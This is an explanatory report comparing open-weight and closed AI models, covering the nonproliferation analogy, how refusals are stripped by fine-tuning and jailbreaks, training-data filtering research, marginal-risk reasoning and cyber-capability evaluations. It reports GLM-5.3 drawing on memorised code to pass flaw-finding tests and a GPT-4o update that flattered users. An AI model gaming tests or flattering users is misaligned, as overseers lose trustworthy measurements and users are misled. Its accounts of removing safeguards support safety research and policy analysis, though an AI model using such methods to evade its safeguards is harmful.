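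The cost test is very strict. At an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, $100,000 buys 50,000 hours on a chip, or about 7.2 × 10²² operations if the chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ per second in practice. That is less than the 10²³ at which the EU starts to classify a model as general-purpose, and less than a hundredth of its threshold for systemic risk. Kimi K3 has 280 times as many parameters as the size test allows. Harris offered these numbers as a starting point and expected a standards body to adjust them, but as written they would exempt few models other than small or specialised ones.

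Harris would also allow release if developers could prove that misuse was impossible, but this exception is narrow too. Any model that can write a good business letter can also write a fraudulent one, so hardly any developer of a general-purpose model could qualify. A workable rule would have to depend on how serious the misuse could be.

### The nuclear comparison

One objection to Harris is that hostile states can build their own models whatever anyone else publishes. Harris replies that only a few can, and that hundreds or even thousands of other organised groups, such as criminal syndicates, terrorist organisations and smaller militaries, could not train anything close to the latest open models. Harris compares this to nuclear nonproliferation, which tries to keep nuclear weapons in as few hands as possible even though the world can't get rid of them all.

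The comparison has some basis. Klyman and Piliero (2024) note in *AI and the A-bomb* that both technologies depend on scarce physical inputs, such as enriched uranium or plutonium for a bomb and large numbers of advanced chips for a leading AI model. The United States and China control more than two-thirds of the world's computing power. Governments therefore have some chance of limiting who trains the most powerful models.

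Harris, though, is concerned about what happens after training. Someone who downloads a finished model doesn't need the chips that produced it. Klyman and Piliero point out that reactors, fuel and scientists are relatively easy to notice when they cross a border, whereas very little can stop a model from spreading after an open release. This undermines the nuclear comparison but supports Harris's broader case, because it means the best time to act is before release.

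Peaceful and dangerous uses are also harder to separate in AI than in nuclear technology. A country can run nuclear power stations on imported fuel without enriching uranium to bomb grade, and the United States has agreements with nearly 50 countries on roughly those terms. There is no equivalent for language models, because the system that helps a chemist design a drug might also help a terrorist make a neurotoxin. Withholding the weights from the terrorist means withholding them from the chemist too.

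Horowitz and Kahn (2025), in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, doubt that even the chips are comparable to uranium. They cite large-scale smuggling of Nvidia chips to China and argue that more efficient methods may reduce the need for chips. They also point out that even the oldest, crudest nuclear weapon transforms a country's position, while AI's value rises gradually with its performance. That suggests a threshold like the one Harris supports would make more sense than treating every open model as a weapon.

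The most serious problem with the comparison is that the computing power needed for a given AI capability falls so quickly. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner observes that a task that needs a world-class computing cluster can often run on a high-end gaming chip a couple of years later. Toner asks readers to imagine that the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept falling. Inspectors would eventually have to watch anyone with a large enough plot of land, because soil naturally contains traces of uranium. Restrictions on dangerous AI would likewise become more intrusive and less effective over time.

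Toner still sees some use for restrictions and supports limited efforts to lengthen the "adaptation buffer", the time between a capability's first appearance and its general availability. Governments can use that time to prepare by, for example, screening orders for synthetic DNA or improving the security of power grids. Kapoor and Narayanan are more sceptical, because they think nonproliferation can gain a few months at most and that enforcing it would require licences for models and restrictions on open weights. They would rather put the effort into defences.

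Harris calls for a pause on open releases while social networks, phone makers and suppliers of genetic material strengthen their defences, and hopes that open-source AI can flourish afterwards. This is closer to delay than to nonproliferation. It is unclear how much time a rule would add to the lag of four to seven months that, according to AISI, already exists without one.

### What has dated since 2023

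Harris's most vivid example is "Llama 2 Uncensored", a version of Meta's model with the safety features removed. A Berkeley student installed it on a laptop in 15 minutes and asked how to make a bomb from household materials. Harris described its answers as "compelling, if not fully coherent", so the example is better evidence that people could easily remove safeguards than that the model was seriously dangerous. The model is now obsolete, but people can still remove safeguards in the same way, which matters more now that open models are far more capable.

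Some of the other examples never supported the comparison with closed models. Harris cites a fake audio recording that may have influenced an election in Slovakia, but doesn't say that an open model produced it. The article's evidence that AI can deceive people comes partly from GPT-4, which is closed. Part of its evidence on dangerous materials came from testers working on early versions of GPT-4 and Claude 2, which is also closed.

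Concern about dangerous materials has grown since then. Bengio and colleagues report that several developers added safeguards to new models because they couldn't rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

The White House's consultation on public model weights did not support Harris's position. O'Brien (2024) reported in *White House says there's no need to restrict 'open source' AI* that in July 2024 the administration saw no need for restrictions for the time being. The NTIA, the Commerce Department agency responsible for the review, found that the evidence did not yet justify restrictions but recommended that the government build the capacity to monitor open models and act if they became more dangerous.

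The companies have also changed sides. Harris praised OpenAI and Anthropic for deciding that open release didn't fit their principles. OpenAI has since signed the July 2026 letter supporting open weights, and Amazon and more than a hundred other companies had signed it by August, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*. Anthropic said it supported open-weight models "that don't have dangerous capabilities", which is close to Harris's position.

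The biggest change is in who publishes the models. In 2024 Harris and Deb wrote that the main companies releasing open weights were in Europe, the United Arab Emirates, the United Kingdom and the United States. In the original article, Harris had named China, Russia and Iran as countries likely to use AI for influence operations. Chinese companies now publish the strongest open models, so those governments would still have them even if Western developers stopped releasing weights.

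## How well safeguards hold in open and closed models

Harris's case against exemptions depends on the technical claim that developers can prevent much of a model's misuse if they keep its weights private but not if they publish them. Most of a closed model's safeguards do disappear once its weights are public. But closed models' safeguards also fail, and researchers have had some success in making one kind of protection last after release.

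### The layers around a closed model

Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released on 9 June 2026, shows how many safeguards a developer can put on a closed model. Anthropic trained the model to decline dangerous requests. It also runs classifiers, smaller AI systems that check each exchange for signs of harmful work. When a classifier triggers, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), this happens in under 5% of sessions on average, and some of the requests the classifiers catch are harmless. Anthropic also keeps customers' data for 30 days to help detect new kinds of attack, as iTnews reported in *Anthropic releases Mythos-class model for public use*.

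The table adds a closed developer's other powers and shows what happens to each safeguard when the weights become public.

| Safeguard | While the model is closed | Once the weights are public |
|---|---|---|
| Filtered training data | Limits what the model knows | Remains, and can take a lot of fine-tuning to undo |
| Trained refusals | Apply to every user | Remain until someone removes them |
| Input and output filters | Run on the developer's servers | Optional for anyone running the model |
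| Monitoring | The developer can inspect use | Possible only where a host runs the model |
| Identity checks and account bans | The developer decides who gets access | Possible only at hosts, and a banned user can download a copy |
| Patches | Reach everyone at once | Reach only those who install the new version |
| Withdrawal | Ends access for everyone | Stops the developer's own distribution, but existing copies still work |

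Only the first two safeguards are part of the weights. The others require control over access, and AISI points out that a developer who publishes the weights loses these safeguards permanently. A developer can publish filters alongside the weights, which helps businesses that want them. But *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on protecting open models, calls such filters trivial for users to disable.

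Anthropic offers Mythos 5 to a small group of organisations that defend computer systems. It uses the same underlying model as Fable 5, but with some of the safeguards lifted. Anthropic said at the time that Mythos could find and exploit software flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled people. Since the two products differ only in their safeguards, publishing Fable's weights would in effect publish Mythos too.

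This difference also affects how people measure safety. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index of how reliably models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. The firm tests closed models through their developers' own services and open models on local machines without filters, because that is how a motivated attacker would use them. This is realistic, but it compares a closed model and its surrounding safeguards with an open model alone, so the open model could score worse even if its own refusals were just as good.

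### How long trained refusals last

In May 2026 the Financial Times and Alice, an AI safety group, tested open models whose refusals had been removed. The newspaper reported that it took less than ten minutes to strip the refusals from Meta's Llama 3.3, using freely available software and no specialist hardware (also published in The Irish Times as *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*, 2026). The altered model answered questions that the original had refused. An altered version of Google's Gemma 3 responded to a question about a chemical attack and wrote code for stealing credit card details.

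The software's creator told the newspaper that people had used it to make more than 3,500 altered models, which had been downloaded 13 million times in total. The creator also reported removing the safeguards from Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release. These figures suggest that altered models are easy to get, but they don't measure how many people use them or for what. The newspaper reported that the models answered, but not whether their answers were accurate enough to help anyone do harm.

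The companies' responses suggest that they don't expect refusals to hold. Google called the problem "a known technical challenge facing all open models" and said it evaluates its open models before launch. A person close to Meta said the company assesses what its models can do and doesn't publish any that pose a catastrophic risk unless it finds sufficient ways to reduce that risk.

Fine-tuning can also undo more elaborate defences. Each fine-tuning step adjusts the model's weights slightly, based on a small batch of examples. According to Casper and colleagues, dozens of steps have been enough to undo leading safety training and unlearning methods. Inventors of new defences often report better results, but in other researchers' tests the best defences hold for only several hundred steps. Even an attack of several thousand steps may take just minutes and cost tens of dollars.

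Tse and colleagues warn that fine-tuning can also weaken a model's safeguards by accident, even when the data is harmless and commonly used. A hospital that adapts an open model to its own records could therefore make it less safe without noticing.

Some open models rarely refuse requests even before anyone removes their safeguards. When AISI tested the hacking skills of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, safeguards barely hindered the testing. V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, but this did not stop the testers.

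A developer who wants to know how dangerous an open model could become therefore has to test it on the assumption that someone will remove its refusals. OpenAI did this in 2025 before it released gpt-oss, its open-weight model. Petropoulos, Özcan and Reddel recount in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that the company delayed the release, fine-tuned the model to perform malicious tasks under controlled conditions, and concluded that it was no more dangerous than models already available. Hundreds of altered versions appeared after the release. Casper and colleagues knew of no other leading open-weight model whose developer had reported this kind of test before release.

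### Tamper-resistant training and unlearning

Tamper-resistant training aims to make a model's safeguards hard to undo, even for someone who has the weights. In one version, developers simulate tampering during training so that the model learns to withstand it. Unlearning aims to erase particular knowledge from a finished model. A related method, circuit breaking, scrambles the internal signals that dangerous material triggers without changing how the model handles ordinary material.

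These methods have mostly been disappointing, probably because they change how a model behaves more than what it knows. A 2023 paper by Jain and colleagues described fine-tuning as adding a thin "wrapper" over abilities the model still has. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) collects evidence that knowledge suppressed by unlearning often comes back, sometimes after fine-tuning on unrelated tasks. Methods with longer-lasting effects tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.

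Petropoulos and colleagues think it is far too early to dismiss these methods and want more investment in them. Casper and colleagues think it's possible that no method applied after pre-training can reliably remove some kinds of knowledge. They suggest trying tamper-resistant methods during pre-training instead, when the model acquires most of its knowledge.

### Filtering the training data

An attacker cannot recover knowledge that a model never learned. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this idea by training language models from scratch on data with certain biology texts removed. The team came from the research group EleutherAI, AISI and the University of Oxford. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and trained on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words).

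The filter worked in two stages. First, a program searched every document for terms related to biological threats, using a list drawn from 24,453 specialist documents. More than 90% of the training documents contained too few of these terms to need further checking. A small classifier then selected which of the rest to remove, using less than 1% of the computation needed to train the model. In the strictest version, the team skipped the classifier and removed every document the first stage had flagged, about 8% of the main training set.

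The team tested what the models had learned with multiple-choice questions about biology that relates to weapons but is not itself dangerous. On the original test, always picking the longest of the four answers scored 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. So the team removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and also wrote a harder version in which a model never saw the options side by side. The filtered models did about as well as chance on the harder version. They did not do measurably worse on unrelated subjects.

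The filtered models also resisted fine-tuning on relevant biology text for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, more than ten times what earlier defences had withstood. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia articles quickly undid the circuit-breaking defence but left the filtered models' scores unchanged.

Each of the team's fine-tuning attacks took about 17 hours on two high-end chips, which would cost around $100 at an assumed rental price of $3 an hour per chip. Each attack used about 1/1,800 as much text as the model's training. Filtering therefore held against attacks that cost more than the usual ones but were still cheap. The experiment can't show how well filtering would hold against a government or a well-funded criminal group. Casper and colleagues raise the possibility that the main obstacle for attackers is finding suitable text rather than paying for computation, but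 they consider the question open.

Besides filtering, O'Brien and colleagues tried teaching models false information about biological threats by adding rewritten documents to the later part of training. This often raised the filtered models' scores on the test of threat-related knowledge instead of lowering them. The researchers suspect that the false documents still familiarised the models with biology, which helped them guess.

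### Later tests of filtering

Later experiments have mostly supported filtering and suggested ways to strengthen it. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens rather than whole documents. In tests on models with up to 1.8 billion parameters, filtering reduced the unwanted knowledge more in larger models, which is encouraging because larger models are the ones that cause concern. They also found that the developer could restore the knowledge fairly efficiently, while an attacker would still need a lot of compute to do so.

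In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) combined filtering with active suppression. During pre-training, they repeatedly adjusted the model to make it worse at predicting medical text, which stood in for dangerous knowledge. To bring a 1-billion-parameter model back to the level of an unfiltered one, an attacker needed more than 20 times as much medical text as after filtering alone.

*Beyond Data Filtering* proposes confining dangerous knowledge to a small set of parameters, which the developer can delete before release. Filtering depends on finding nearly all the dangerous documents, but in earlier research the confinement method still worked when developers identified only half of them. A developer could also get two models from one training run, a complete one for trusted users and a reduced one for the public.

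These experiments used small models. Kimi K3 has about 400 times as many parameters as the models in *Deep Ignorance*, and Casper and colleagues say it is unclear whether larger models, which learn more from each example, will need more extensive filtering. There is also less evidence on specialised biology models. The developers of Evo 2, a model that works with genetic sequences, left certain viral genomes out of its training data. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) notes that later fine-tuning improved some capabilities of concern, but that nobody knows how capable the model would have been without the filtering.

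### What filtering cannot prevent

A filtered model can still use information that someone gives it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and asked models each one with and without the abstract. When the models could read the abstract, filtering gave little protection. Circuit breaking helped on this test, but none of the defences held when the researchers combined different kinds of attack.

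Researchers disagree about how much this matters. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can find a paper with a search tool can also read it without a model, so the model may add little. But Casper and colleagues note that human experts are better than novices at finding answers online, and that the same may be true of models. If so, a model that lacks the relevant knowledge would be less useful to an attacker than one that has it, even with a search engine. As far as they know, nobody has tested this directly in large models.

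Filtering also works better for some harms than others. Casper and colleagues, several of whom worked on *Deep Ignorance*, conclude that it can limit a model's knowledge of a whole scientific field but does little about general tendencies, such as toxicity or a willingness to help with harmful requests. One group found filtering ineffective in gpt-oss. Hacking is particularly difficult to filter for because defenders and attackers need much of the same knowledge. Filtering, the most durable safeguard for open models, is therefore better suited to biology than to cybersecurity, the area where governments worried most about the new models of 2026.

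Filtering has drawbacks even where it works. The medical text that Glarou and Jaggi suppressed would be valuable in most models, and knowledge that is actually dangerous also overlaps with useful science. Kawin Ethayarajh of the University of Chicago told the Financial Times that filtering could leave models "naive" and unable to recognise malicious use. *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (2026) raises the political objection that the same methods let a developer or a government remove any information it dislikes. Users of an open model could not easily restore the missing information, for the same reason that an attacker couldn't.

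### Jailbreaks of closed models

Closed models have more layers of protection, but people still get past them. *AI Safety Can Be Lied To* (Brinsa, November 2026) describes covert tests by a US government watchdog in which four leading chatbots at first refused to help plan attacks but later helped.

Fable 5 had unusually strong protection. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company, the US government, AISI and private organisations spent thousands of hours in total trying to get past the model's safeguards before launch. They found no universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of forbidden behaviour. But researchers at Amazon soon found a narrower jailbreak that got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one.

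Anthropic says in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it is probably impossible to make any model fully immune to jailbreaks. It therefore sets its classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, including some from honest users, so that a minor jailbreak is more likely to expose something harmless than something dangerous.

The main difference from an open model is that the developer of a closed model can still strengthen its safeguards after someone gets around them. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's method in over 99% of cases and applied it to every user of Fable, though it also flags more harmless coding requests. Once someone has altered a copy of an open model, the developer can't repair it. That person can share the altered copy, so later users don't need any skill.

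Anthropic is working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a scale for rating jailbreaks, and its draft criteria are useful for this comparison. They ask:

- how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools;
- how many kinds of attack it works for;
- how much effort it takes to turn into an actual attack;
- how easily someone could find it.

An altered open model would rate badly on breadth, because it may answer harmful requests on many subjects, and on how easy it is to find, because anyone can download it. How much it helps an attacker depends on the original model's abilities, and a weak model may not help at all.

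### Theft of weights and distillation

Someone who steals a closed model's weights has the same access as someone who downloads an open model, though the closed model stays secured against everyone else. A spy agency might keep the weights secret, which would do less damage than a public release, but a thief could also post them online. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed theft as of December 2025.

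Withholding only part of a model is unlikely to be a simple solution. Some researchers have studied systems in which users run most of a model themselves while the developer keeps the rest on its servers. Casper and colleagues warn that attackers can easily reconstruct the withheld part if it is small, and that nobody yet knows how much of a large model a developer would have to withhold.

A developer can distill a strong closed model without access to its weights by sending it a large number of questions and training another model on the answers. The second model can acquire some of the first one's abilities, but the first developer's filters, monitoring and account bans don't carry over. If the second developer publishes its model's weights, anyone can use those abilities.

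iTnews reported that Anthropic's Fable 5 uses a classifier to look for large-scale distillation and a separate, covert measure to make the model less useful to people who appear to be building a competing frontier model. Anthropic doesn't tell users when the covert measure takes effect, so a legitimate researcher could get worse answers without knowing why.

It is unclear how well these measures work. If White House officials are right that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on Fable's outputs, Anthropic's defences failed quickly. Fable had been publicly available for less than three weeks in total when Moonshot launched K3 in July. Distillation is hard to prevent completely because any useful answer to a customer can also be used to train another model.

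### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The clearest advantage of keeping a model closed is that its developer can recall it. In April 2025 OpenAI returned GPT-4o users to an earlier version after outside testers found that an update flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI could not do the same with the larger gpt-oss model, which according to Casper and colleagues is downloaded over 3 million times a month from Hugging Face alone.

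The withdrawal of Anthropic's two models in June 2026 was much more drastic. Anthropic cut off every user's access to both after receiving an export order on 12 June, three days after launch. The order required a licence to provide either model to any foreign national, even one living in the United States, as Khawam (2026) explains in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*. It also covered foreign nationals on Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic's older models stayed available.

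*Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the government let Anthropic restore Mythos to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies on 26 June. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day with its new classifier. Anthropic was able to stop Fable worldwide, change its safeguards and bring it back in under three weeks.

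It is less clear that the withdrawal made anyone safer. Anthropic tested other models on the tasks in Amazon's report and found that several weaker ones, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could produce the one demonstration of an exploit. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but if it is correct, the order cut off Fable's customers while the reported capability remained available elsewhere. A recall helps most when the model can do something dangerous that no other available model can.

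Security teams lost access to Mythos for at least two weeks, although Anthropic had offered it to them specifically for defence. Fortune (2026) described foreign customers, including many of Europe's largest companies, as "collateral damage" in a dispute between Anthropic and the administration. Tom's Hardware reported that France cited the episode when it announced it would replace the American data firm Palantir with a domestic supplier.

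The episode also shows that the power to recall a model, which lets a developer stop criminals, lets a government cut off law-abiding businesses too. Fortune suggested that the order may have had less to do with foreign users than with Anthropic itself, which President Trump had attacked publicly. Anthropic called it a misunderstanding. Whatever the motive, customers lost access because of a letter that, according to the company, gave no details of the security concern.

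### Differences of kind and of degree

Developers could narrow some of the gaps between open and closed models with more work. Both kinds of model can refuse dangerous requests, and determined people can get past the refusals in both, though closed models are usually harder to misuse because they have more layers of safeguards. Developers can filter training data for either kind. With better methods, an open model could become hard to adapt to a particular harmful purpose, and it could then offer more protection than a closed model from a careless developer.

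Once people run a model's weights on their own machines, the developer can no longer monitor use, ban users, or patch or recall those copies. This is a difference in kind between open and closed models, because no improvement to the model would restore those controls. The developer of a closed model would also lose them if the weights were stolen, and distillation could reproduce some of the model's abilities outside the developer's control.

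"Secured" is therefore too strong a word for closed models, but Harris is right that their developers keep powers that open developers give up. Those powers protect people only if the developer uses them. A company that keeps no logs, ignores reports of abuse and never patches its model loses most of the safety advantage of keeping it closed.

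## What a release adds to existing risk

A developer who publishes a model's weights permanently loses the ability to monitor, patch or recall it. How much that matters depends on what people could already do without those weights. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) defines the marginal risk of open models as the extra risk from their deliberate misuse, compared with closed models or older technologies such as web search. Most of the paper's 25 authors were academics, but some worked for Meta, Hugging Face and the Open Source Initiative, which all had an interest in openness.

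### Six steps for assessing marginal risk

Kapoor and colleagues propose working through six steps for each kind of misuse:

1. Name the threat, including who would misuse the model, how, and with what resources.
2. Estimate the risk that exists without open models.
3. List the defences that exist without open models, such as spam filters or criminal laws.
4. Give evidence of what open models add, given those risks and defences.
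5. Judge how easily society could defend itself against the addition, perhaps with the help of open models.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues try the steps on two cases. The first is fake sexual images. People had long made these with Photoshop, but open image models can be fine-tuned to depict a particular person, and non-experts can then use the fine-tuned model. The researchers conclude that open models clearly added risk in this case. The second is automated searches for software flaws. Attackers and defenders already had good free tools for this, and in early 2024 the researchers knew of no evidence that criminals had succeeded in using open models to do it. Their assessment of this second case is now much more out of date than their assessment of the first.

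They also checked earlier studies of seven kinds of misuse and found that most did not clearly assess marginal risk. An incomplete study isn't necessarily wrong, as they point out, but it can't establish on its own that open models increase the risk.

The result depends heavily on the baseline. In the second and third steps, the baseline is a world with no open models. The fourth also allows a comparison with the same model offered only as a service. Developers deciding whether to publish tend to ask the narrower question of whether their model is more dangerous than the open models people can already download. This is the easiest of the three standards to meet, and it gets easier with every release.

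### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the chance of a certain serious attack is 2.0% a year, and releasing an open model raises it to 2.3%. The release adds 0.3 percentage points.

The developer might reply that a competitor was going to publish an equally capable open model five months later anyway. If so, the release adds risk for only those five months, which comes to 0.3 × 5/12 = 0.125 points for the year.

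Now suppose there are ten such releases, each adding 0.3 percentage points. The yearly chance of an attack rises from 2.0% to 2.0 + (10 × 0.3) = 5.0%, so the risk more than doubles even though each increase is small.

The five-month deduction makes this worse. If all ten developers use it, each accepts responsibility for 0.125 points in the year after its release, for a total of 1.25 points. The full increase is 3 points, so no developer accepts responsibility for the remaining 1.75. Each developer's arithmetic is correct, because none of them could have prevented that part of the risk by holding back alone, but a rule that bound all ten could have prevented it.

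### The objection that small steps accumulate

As the example shows, the main objection to judging releases by marginal risk is that the total can become large even if every developer can truthfully say that its model adds little to what already exists.

Real models have improved in steps like these. In December 2025 CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, called Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking "only a modest improvement" on an earlier open model, DeepSeek V3.1. On Cybench, a set of problems from hacking competitions, both solved 40%. But DeepSeek's original R1, from January of that year, had solved only 16.7%. On CVE-Bench, which tests whether a model can exploit known flaws in web software, the scores of four successive Chinese open models were 26.7%, 36.0%, 36.7% and 50.5%. One of those steps was too small to matter, yet in ten months the score had nearly doubled.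 (Scores are not risks, of course. A model that solves twice as many problems doesn't make an attack twice as likely.)

One reply is that defences also improve, which is why Kapoor and colleagues included the fifth step. Suppose that between each release and the next, defenders remove half of the risk that has built up. Ten releases of 0.3 points would then bring the yearly chance to about 2.6% instead of 5%. This depends on defenders keeping pace, and they have less time if releases come faster.

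Another reply is that the risks added by each release overlap, so it is wrong to add 0.3 points every time. This is convincing for scams, where one good open model is enough. For harder crimes, a tenth model can add more risk than the first nine together if it is the first that can do the task.

A critic of the objection can also point out that the risk would have risen above 2.0% even without open models, because closed models improve too and people jailbreak them. Nobody knows how much of the rise to 5% would have happened anyway.

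These replies are good reasons not to add up the steps mechanically, but they are a weaker defense of comparing each model only with the last one. A developer can avoid that problem by also asking whether the model crosses a fixed level of danger, regardless of what else is available. OpenAI assessed gpt-oss both ways in 2025.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI tried to find out how dangerous a skilled, well-funded attacker could make gpt-oss. They assumed the attacker could not train such a model from scratch but could spend millions of dollars on further training. They first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests until it almost never refused. Then they gave it a web browser and trained it on biology problems using OpenAI's best methods.

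They compared the result with three open models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and with a version of OpenAI's closed model o3 that didn't refuse. The biology tests covered unwritten laboratory know-how, finding mistakes in experimental procedures, diagnosing failed experiments, and planning attacks.

The altered gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on the test of laboratory know-how and scored lower on the other tests. It was generally the best of the open models, though often by a small margin. It roughly tied with Kimi K2 on know-how and with all three other open models on one set of long written answers. It was clearly ahead only on diagnosing failed experiments. On outside tests run with SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, it scored about 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek's model with a browser. It fell short of human experts at correcting procedures.

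OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the altered model did not reach "High", a fixed level of danger, in biology or cybersecurity. A model is High in biology if it could give novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. OpenAI was already treating ChatGPT Agent, one of its closed products, as High in biology. It was therefore keeping its more dangerous system behind a service while giving away a less dangerous one, which is roughly the arrangement Harris would want.

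Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with other models and concluded that its release "may contribute a small amount" of new biological capability without significantly advancing the frontier. The accumulation objection is about this kind of finding. They gave the rival open models no malicious training, so they probably overstated how far gpt-oss was ahead. But this also means they compared it with models whose own worst case was unknown.

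More recent government testing has given the public less information about biological risk. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2, an open model released that June, answered sensitive biological questions more often and in more detail than American models, though less often than other Chinese ones. CAISI scored whether the model complied and how much detail it gave, but not whether its answers were correct, so the result provides little evidence of how much GLM-5.2 would add to the risk of a biological attack.

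### How far open models lag in cyber ability

The evidence on hacking is much better. AISI estimates how far open models lag behind closed ones by finding the closed model that performs about as well as a given open one and counting the months between their releases. Using two kinds of test, it found in July 2026 that the lag was four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

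The first is a set of 70 short tasks, ranging from ones a data analyst might manage to ones that need ten years' experience in security. At every level of difficulty, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched a closed model released five months before it.

The second is a simulated company network called The Last Ones, with about 20 machines. A complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. It matched the newer Opus 4.6 for eleven steps and then stalled. AISI puts less weight on this result because it has fewer networks than short tasks and can't tell whether a model that stalls lacks hacking skill or persistence.

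AISI and CAISI then tested Kimi K3 together and published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July, four days before Moonshot released the weights. K3 reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average, while the best American models reached 28.5. On ExploitBench, the test based on 41 flaws in Chrome, K3 never gained full control of the program it was attacking. The best models did so for 20 of the flaws on average.

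K3 completed all 32 steps in one of its ten attempts, a result that averages hide. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to do that, in April 2026, so by that measure the lag was about three months. The best closed models are more reliable, finishing six or seven times out of ten, but an attacker who can keep trying may need only one success.

*Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, from the private security firm Irregular, reports similar results. K3 was the first open-weight model to complete any of Irregular's multi-stage attack scenarios, which no publicly tested model, open or closed, could do at the end of 2025. K3 made progress on the firm's hardest tests, which involve finding unknown flaws in real software, but did not complete any of them.

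### GLM-5.3 and the tests since August

Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August 2026, after a short delay for safety testing, and it soon overtook K3. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) compares it with Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release in the spring. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that on ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 built complete attacks in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56. On a second, internal test, GLM-5.3 took full control in 4% of 100 tasks, while GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 failed at all of them.

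Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai and gains if customers think open models are dangerous, but others have found much the same strength. In September, CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for cyber tasks so far and put it about four months behind the leading American systems, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. Irregular found that GLM-5.3 could complete three of 13 attack scenarios, the firm's best result for an open model. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a separate assessment, but the two sets of scenarios were not identical.

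The research group Epoch AI gives a longer estimate. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry estimates that GLM-5.3 matches the best closed models from six to seven months earlier on the group's index of cyber ability.

| Open model | Who measured | Basis | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models released January to September 2025 | AISI | Internal evaluations | 6 to 10 months |
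| DeepSeek V4-Pro | AISI | 70 short tasks | 5 months |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI | 70 short tasks | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI | Simulated networks | Just under 7 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | Several hacking benchmarks | About 4 months |
| GLM-5.3 | CAISI, as reported by The Straits Times | Overall cyber ability | About 4 months |
| GLM-5.3 | Barry | Epoch AI's cyber index | 6 to 7 months |

The lag shrank between 2025 and mid-2026. Whether it has kept shrinking is much less clear, since the two estimates for GLM-5.3 fall within the range AISI had already given for GLM-5.2.

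A lag in months can also stay the same while the difference in ability grows, if the best closed models are improving faster. On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) described a harder simulated network, with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. Two OpenAI models broke into it in every completed run, while an earlier one, GPT-5.6 Sol, had failed every time. GLM-5.3 matched the closed models of the spring, which are no longer the best.

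### What the tests leave out

Most of these figures compare what models can do without safeguards. AISI and CAISI tested the American models with the developers' outer safeguards, such as filters, switched off. That is the right way to measure ability, but criminals have to use those models with the safeguards on. In Anthropic's simulated tests, simple tricks got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time but never worked against Claude models with their safeguards on. If that holds up outside Anthropic's own tests, an open model four months behind may already be the best model many criminals can use.

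The simulated networks are easier to attack than real ones. The Last Ones has no defenders, and models aren't penalized for setting off alarms. The model starts with access to the network, and a route to the target is known to exist. UK AISI and CAISI concluded only that K3 could attack small, weakly defended company systems if someone directed it to and gave it access to the network.

Some test scores may overstate what open models can do. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that Irregular examined runs in which GLM-5.3 found flaws testers had planted in open-source code, and that in about 80% of them the model had drawn on code it remembered from training. Irregular has seen closed models do this too. The developer of GLM-5.2 placed it between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 at coding, but CAISI found that it did significantly worse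 than the older Opus 4.6 on a private test that could not have leaked into its training data.

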